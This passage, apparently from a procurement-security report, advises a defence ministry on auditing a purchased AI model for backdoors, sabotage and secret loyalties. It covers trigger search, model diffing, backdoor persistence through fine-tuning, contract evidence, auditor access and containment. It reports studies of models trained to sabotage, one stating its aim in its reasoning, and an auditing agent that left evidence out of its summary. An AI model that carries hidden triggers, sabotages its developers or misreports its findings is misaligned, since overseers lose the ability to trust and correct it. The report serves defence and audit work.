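Another Anthropic team (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

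On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations but left that evidence out of its overall report. A ministry that receives an automated audit should therefore have someone read the most suspicious conversations as well as the summary. The test was also fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote openly about its goal of sabotage in its reasoning.

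### How provenance narrows the search

The table compares what auditors can do with each level of access.

| Access | What it allows | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Testing with many prompts | Caught three open saboteurs, but missed the hidden aim in the 2025 game |
| Weights | Reconstructing triggers, reading internal activity, comparing with a known parent | Found 36 of 41 fixed-response backdoors in small models |
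| Weights and training records | Searching the data for triggers, and tracing when a backdoor appeared | Three of three teams found the hidden aim in 2025 |

Records help by greatly reducing the number of possible triggers auditors have to test. If a trigger is five tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^25 possible triggers, far too many to test. But suppose the records show that one engineer added 2,000 conversations without a proper review, each 500 tokens long. Those conversations contain at most about a million different five-token sequences, and a system that answers 100 prompts a second could try them all in under three hours. Auditors would still have to recognise the bad behaviour, and a trigger based on meaning might not appear as a fixed phrase.

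An auditor who knows a backdoor's trigger can use saved checkpoints to find when the backdoor appeared. If the company kept 1,000 checkpoints, the auditor could test the middle one, then search the first half if the backdoor was present or the second half if it was not. Repeating this about ten times would narrow the search to the training between two checkpoints, provided the backdoor stayed in the model once it had appeared. The records for that period would show which data went in and who had approved it.

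Knowing a model's parent also helps. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes two ways to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. One isolates the main pattern of change in the weights, where the implanted behaviours tend to be concentrated. The other exaggerates the differences between the two models' answers. If an ancestry test identified the parent of the invented laptop model, auditors could try both. These methods would probably miss a backdoor that was already in the parent, because both models would have it.

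*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a model with a secret loyalty must favour some particular person or organisation, which gives defenders something specific to look for. The ministry could test how the model treats its investors, senior executives, suppliers and rival governments. The advantage is limited, though, because Lamerton and Roger's questioning usually failed even when they knew which politician their model favoured.

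### Training the backdoor away

A ministry that can't find a backdoor could still train the model further on clean data and hope to erase any it missed. Training on clean text weakened one of the simpler backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, but those in the Sleeper Agents study and Hu and colleagues' work often survived. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) lists persistence through fine-tuning among the main properties of backdoor attacks.

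In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor that standard training cannot remove. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under such training. A careful buyer would probably notice that training had no effect, so the more realistic danger is a model that learns normally and keeps its backdoor.

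Specialised methods do better than ordinary fine-tuning in some tests. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even without the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and output its own trigger, which defenders could use against the backdoor.

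Without knowing the trigger, the ministry would struggle to tell whether any of this had worked. A model that behaved well in every test before the extra training would behave well afterwards whether or not the backdoor was gone. Fewer bad answers in testing could mean the backdoor had become harder to find, as happened with some of the Sleeper Agents models. If the ministry knew the trigger, it could test the model with it before and after the training, though a second backdoor might remain.

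The company's signature and earlier test results would not cover the retrained model either. The ministry would have to record its own data and staff and repeat the tests, including tests of written work. Harabor and colleagues found that their attempts to switch off backdoors damaged a model's written answers, and that multiple-choice benchmarks could miss this damage.

If auditors find the poisoned data, a more dependable remedy is to return to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on it and resume training without it. The company can do this only if it kept that checkpoint and recorded when the data was first used in training.

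## Setting the terms of purchase and judging the evidence offered

The ministry should require such checkpoints and records before it signs a contract. If the model already exists, the ministry has to accept whatever the company kept and write stricter terms for the next version.

### Four ways to support a claim

Suppose the invented company claims that two people approved each of the 400 changes to its post-training data. The easiest evidence to provide is the company's own signed statement. The signature would help the ministry in court if the claim were false, but it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true.

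An outside auditor could read the approval log. If two of the 400 changes lacked a second approval and the auditor read 40 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be only 19%. Software can check all 400 for a second name, so the auditor should spend the time on what software can't judge, such as whether the approvers looked at the data. The auditor also needs a way to tell whether the log is complete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises auditors to compare a company's list of models with its training-job logs. It also calls for independent audits of training environments and data pipelines at least once a year, and for checks that the company fixed what earlier audits found.

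A government inspector may have legal powers and intelligence files that private auditors lack, but may also face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A ministry in another country would also worry that the inspecting government might itself want a model that favoured it.

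A computer can check some claims without relying on anyone's word. If attested software loads only files that have two digital signatures, the ministry can confirm that every file in the run had both, but not that two different people held the keys or that either had read the file. Machine-checked evidence is usually the strongest available, but it supports only narrow claims, so the ministry will need auditors to check the rest.

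### Turning the checks into contract terms

The ministry could put these demands in its contract:

| Claim | Evidence | Who supplies and checks it | When | If it proves false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the file the testers examined | Signature covering the hash of every file | Company signs, ministry checks | Every delivery and start-up | The ministry does not load the model |
| Nobody could change the model alone | Signed count of people by type of access, and the full approval log | Company signs, auditor checks | Every training run, and at least yearly | No new versions until the company closes the gap and reviews past changes |
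| The company declared all its data | Root hash from before training, data records, suppliers' signed deliveries | Company and suppliers sign, auditor checks | Every training run | The company traces the undeclared data and, if necessary, retrains from an earlier checkpoint |
| The company declared every parent and teacher model | List with hashes and prompts, early checkpoints | Company supplies, ministry runs its own ancestry test | Every new model | Refund and the right to cancel |
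| Training followed the recorded procedure | Storage logs, random re-runs where possible | Company supplies, auditor checks | Every training run | The ministry restricts the model to low-risk work |
| Nobody interfered with the machines | Hardware reports, seals, maintenance records | Cloud company supplies, inspector checks | Throughout the run | The company treats all later checkpoints as suspect |
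| Tests found no hidden behaviour | Full results, including failures | Independent testers | Every version, including compressed ones | The ministry withdraws the model from affected work |
| The service runs the agreed model | Attested hash of the weights | Provider's machines report, ministry's software checks | Every session | The software stops sending requests |

The penalties should depend on how the error came to light. If any wrong entry could lose the company the contract, its staff would have reason not to look for mistakes. The contract could instead require notice of errors within 48 hours, let the company correct honest mistakes without penalty, and reserve refunds and cancellation for concealment or serious negligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that a White House task force told AI companies in October to report incidents.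 The ministry should ask for a copy of any report about its model.

Compensation is of limited use to a defence ministry, because money won't undo a bad military decision. The rights to stop using the model, keep an older version and see the relevant records matter more. The company should therefore have to keep its logs and checkpoints for as long as the ministry uses the model, and for a few years afterwards.

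The ministry may have too little bargaining power to get all this, just as the Pentagon had too little with advanced chip makers. If so, several buyers could ask for the same audit and share the report. A bank and a hospital would want most of the same evidence, and the company would have to open its systems to only one audit team.

### What an auditor needs to see

Every auditor who is given access to those systems becomes another insider. An auditor who can read the weights may be able to copy them, and one who can change them could plant a backdoor. Training records would help a rival reproduce the company's methods.

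*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines this problem for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including some from AI companies. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models, not government inspectors.

The paper uses three levels of access. At the black-box level, an evaluator can only question the model and read basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible token, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access includes the full weights, the training data and the company's internal documents. Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each type of access contributes to different risks. This is part of their matrix:

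| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Copying of methods | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable | Low |
| Weights and internal activity, read only | High | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weights and safeguards, with power to change them | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | High |
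| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and the paper describes them as indicative. They are still useful to the ministry because the power to change a model was rated the most dangerous kind of access across all the risks, and a provenance audit hardly needs it. An auditor can trace who did what from records, and can run any test that alters the weights on a copy, which the company then deletes.

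Read access is harder to avoid, and it has led to leaks. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues recommend protected environments from which nobody can export files, along with session logs, screening of evaluators, passwords that expire automatically and a duty to destroy data afterwards.

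In the invented case, the audit might work like this:

1. Six vetted auditors spend four weeks in a room at the company, using machines with no outside connection.
2. They hash the weights on those machines and compare the result with the ministry's copy. Without this step, the company could show them a clean model and deliver another.
3. They bring their own software, which the company inspects before they install it.
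4. They read the data records, approval logs and storage logs, and choose for themselves which entries to follow up.
5. The company checks their report for secrets before it leaves the room. It may remove technical details but not findings, and a cleared third person settles disputes.

The company might prefer one team to see the weights and another to see the data, so that nobody could steal both. That would reduce the damage from a leak, but it could also keep either team from connecting a strange behaviour to the training documents that caused it. As in the Pentagon's chip trials, such connections may be the best clues, so one small team with access to both is probably better.

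The contract should list the files and logs the auditors may see. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises independent evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what this means. They also cite a 2025 British government paper that found evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because companies fear leaks.

### The rules in December 2026

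Most existing rules deal with what a model can do rather than who made it, so the ministry cannot simply copy its requirements from them.

The US government proposed new contract terms for AI around the time of its dispute with Anthropic, and they were still a proposal in late June. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, reports that the terms would give the government free use of any AI tool it buys and impose other conditions. As the firm describes them, they mainly concern what the buyer may do with a model, so the ministry would learn little from them about the staff, data, weights or infrastructure behind it.

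The US defence act for 2026 is closer to what the ministry needs. Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks that include insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the 2027 act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate bill would also make the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. How far the requirements or the guidance covered staff or data would depend largely on what the Pentagon wrote.

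The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Agencies decide which models qualify by using classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model with a backdoor could go through this process without anyone looking for the backdoor.

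The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that many details of the process were confidential. A foreign ministry could therefore learn little from knowing that a model had gone through it. The Federation would have federally funded research centres do independent assessments, because AI developers do not pay for the centres' work.

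Outside auditors do appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to these dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

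- By 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. 凤凰网 adds that the signatories have not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor. Mascellino describes the controls as covering models' abilities and behaviour, including whether they break into other systems, and not the staff or the training data. But if the ministry's supplier had signed, its auditor would already have some access, and the ministry could pay to extend the audit to approval logs and data records.

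The European Union has the broadest binding rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack and protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice adds background checks for people who could reach unreleased weights and checks of training data for signs of tampering. However, the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security. A developer that sells the same model commercially in Europe still has duties under the Act, but the ministry would have to write its own rules for a military version.

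Britain has no comparable act. Its AI Security Institute tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the government has a roadmap for developing a market for outside assurance, but neither gives buyers a right to evidence about a model's origin.

| Rule | Force | Staff | Data | Weights | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act for 2026 | Law ordering a framework | Insider threats | Poisoning | Tampering and theft | Supply chain and physical security |
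| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary for developers | No | No | Tests of cyber abilities | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No | Controls on behaviour | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code optional | Background checks in the code | Public summary, and tampering checks in the code | Evaluation and protection | Protection |
| UK testing and roadmap | Voluntary | No duty | No duty | Tests of some models | No duty |

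### The ministry's decision

Suppose the invented company offers signed weights, an audited statement about its staff, a root hash from before training, and data records that auditors can read. Attested machines ran the last rounds of post-training, but the company cannot repeat the reinforcement learning exactly. The ministry's own tests find no undeclared parent model and no backdoor. The ministry's answer should depend on how it will use the model.

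| Use | Minimum evidence | Doubt that remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting unclassified text | Signed weights or an attested service, the company's statement on staff and data, ordinary tests for errors and political slant | A slant too slight for the tests, or a trigger nobody has typed | Buy, and have a person read every draft |
| Analysing classified reports | All of the above, with the weights on the ministry's isolated machines, an outside audit of staff access and data, and backdoor tests that use the weights and training records | Poisoned web pages that the company recorded correctly, or a loyalty that leaves out inconvenient facts | Buy for a one-year trial, with analysts checking important findings against the original reports |
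| Operating inside weapons or network defence | All of the above, with exact replay of post-training, inspected hardware, tests in the same software the ministry will use, and limits enforced outside the model | A trigger that an enemy can present whenever it chooses | Refuse, but let the model advise network defenders |

The main reason to treat the third use differently is that the enemy can control the model's input. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger could paint it on a vehicle or put it in the network traffic that a defensive model processes. The trigger is much less likely to turn up when someone is drafting a press release. Intelligence reports fall in between, because an adversary could plant a phrase in a message it expects the ministry to intercept.

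Refusing the model also carries a risk, because attackers with the newest models may move faster than human defenders. An overly cautious ministry could lose a network to an ordinary attack while guarding against a hypothetical backdoor. If the company later supplied the missing evidence, the ministry could let the model take small, reversible steps, such as disconnecting one computer for ten minutes, while a separate program limited how many it could disconnect in an hour. The ministry would have to keep its older detection software running, because a backdoored model could also do harm by ignoring an attack. The same argument does not justify letting the model fire a weapon, because a mistaken shot can't be reversed.

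### Working with a model that might be disloyal

The most dependable precaution is to limit what the model can do. A model that works with classified reports could be allowed to read only one case at a time and write only to a drafts folder, with no connection to the internet or other systems. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since a disloyal model might ignore an instruction. The model could still mislead an analyst, but it could not send the reports to anyone or delete them.

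To catch misleading summaries, the ministry could give the same reports to a second supplier's model. Two summaries will differ in wording even when neither is misleading, so the ministry should compare details that software can match, such as names, dates and quantities. If these details differed for 80 of 1,000 reports, an analyst could read those 80 and skip most of the rest, though the comparison would miss anything that both summaries left out.

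This works well only if the suppliers are unrelated. Suppose each model has a 2% chance of having a certain hidden bias. If the causes are independent, the chance that both have it is 0.04%. If half of each model's risk comes from a source they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times as high.

Developers often use the same sources, such as Common Crawl's web pages, Mercor's contractors and Qwen's weights. The ministry should compare the two suppliers' lists of data, contractors and teacher models, and run an ancestry test on the weights. These checks would still miss undeclared distillation.

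Freezing a version means continuing to use the exact file that passed the tests until a replacement has passed them too. This protects against harmful updates but not against a backdoor already in the file. A date can trigger such a backdoor, as in the Sleeper Agents study, so testers should include future dates in their prompts. A frozen model also grows outdated and misses fixes for newly discovered weaknesses, so the ministry should set a date to review it.

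Another reason for a foreign ministry to hold its own copy of a model is that the copy would keep running on the ministry's machines if the US government restricted access, although updates and repairs might stop. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access.

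The most expensive option is to commission a separately trained model. The ministry could choose the data and have its own auditors present from the start, which would fill many gaps in the records. A frontier model would probably cost too much for one customer, but a much smaller model could check whether a summary had left out an important paragraph. Its training set could be small enough for people to examine a useful share of it.

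The checking model would probably miss subtle deceptions that a more capable one could catch. It would also have to be trained from random weights, without any text written by the main model, or it could inherit the bias it was meant to detect.
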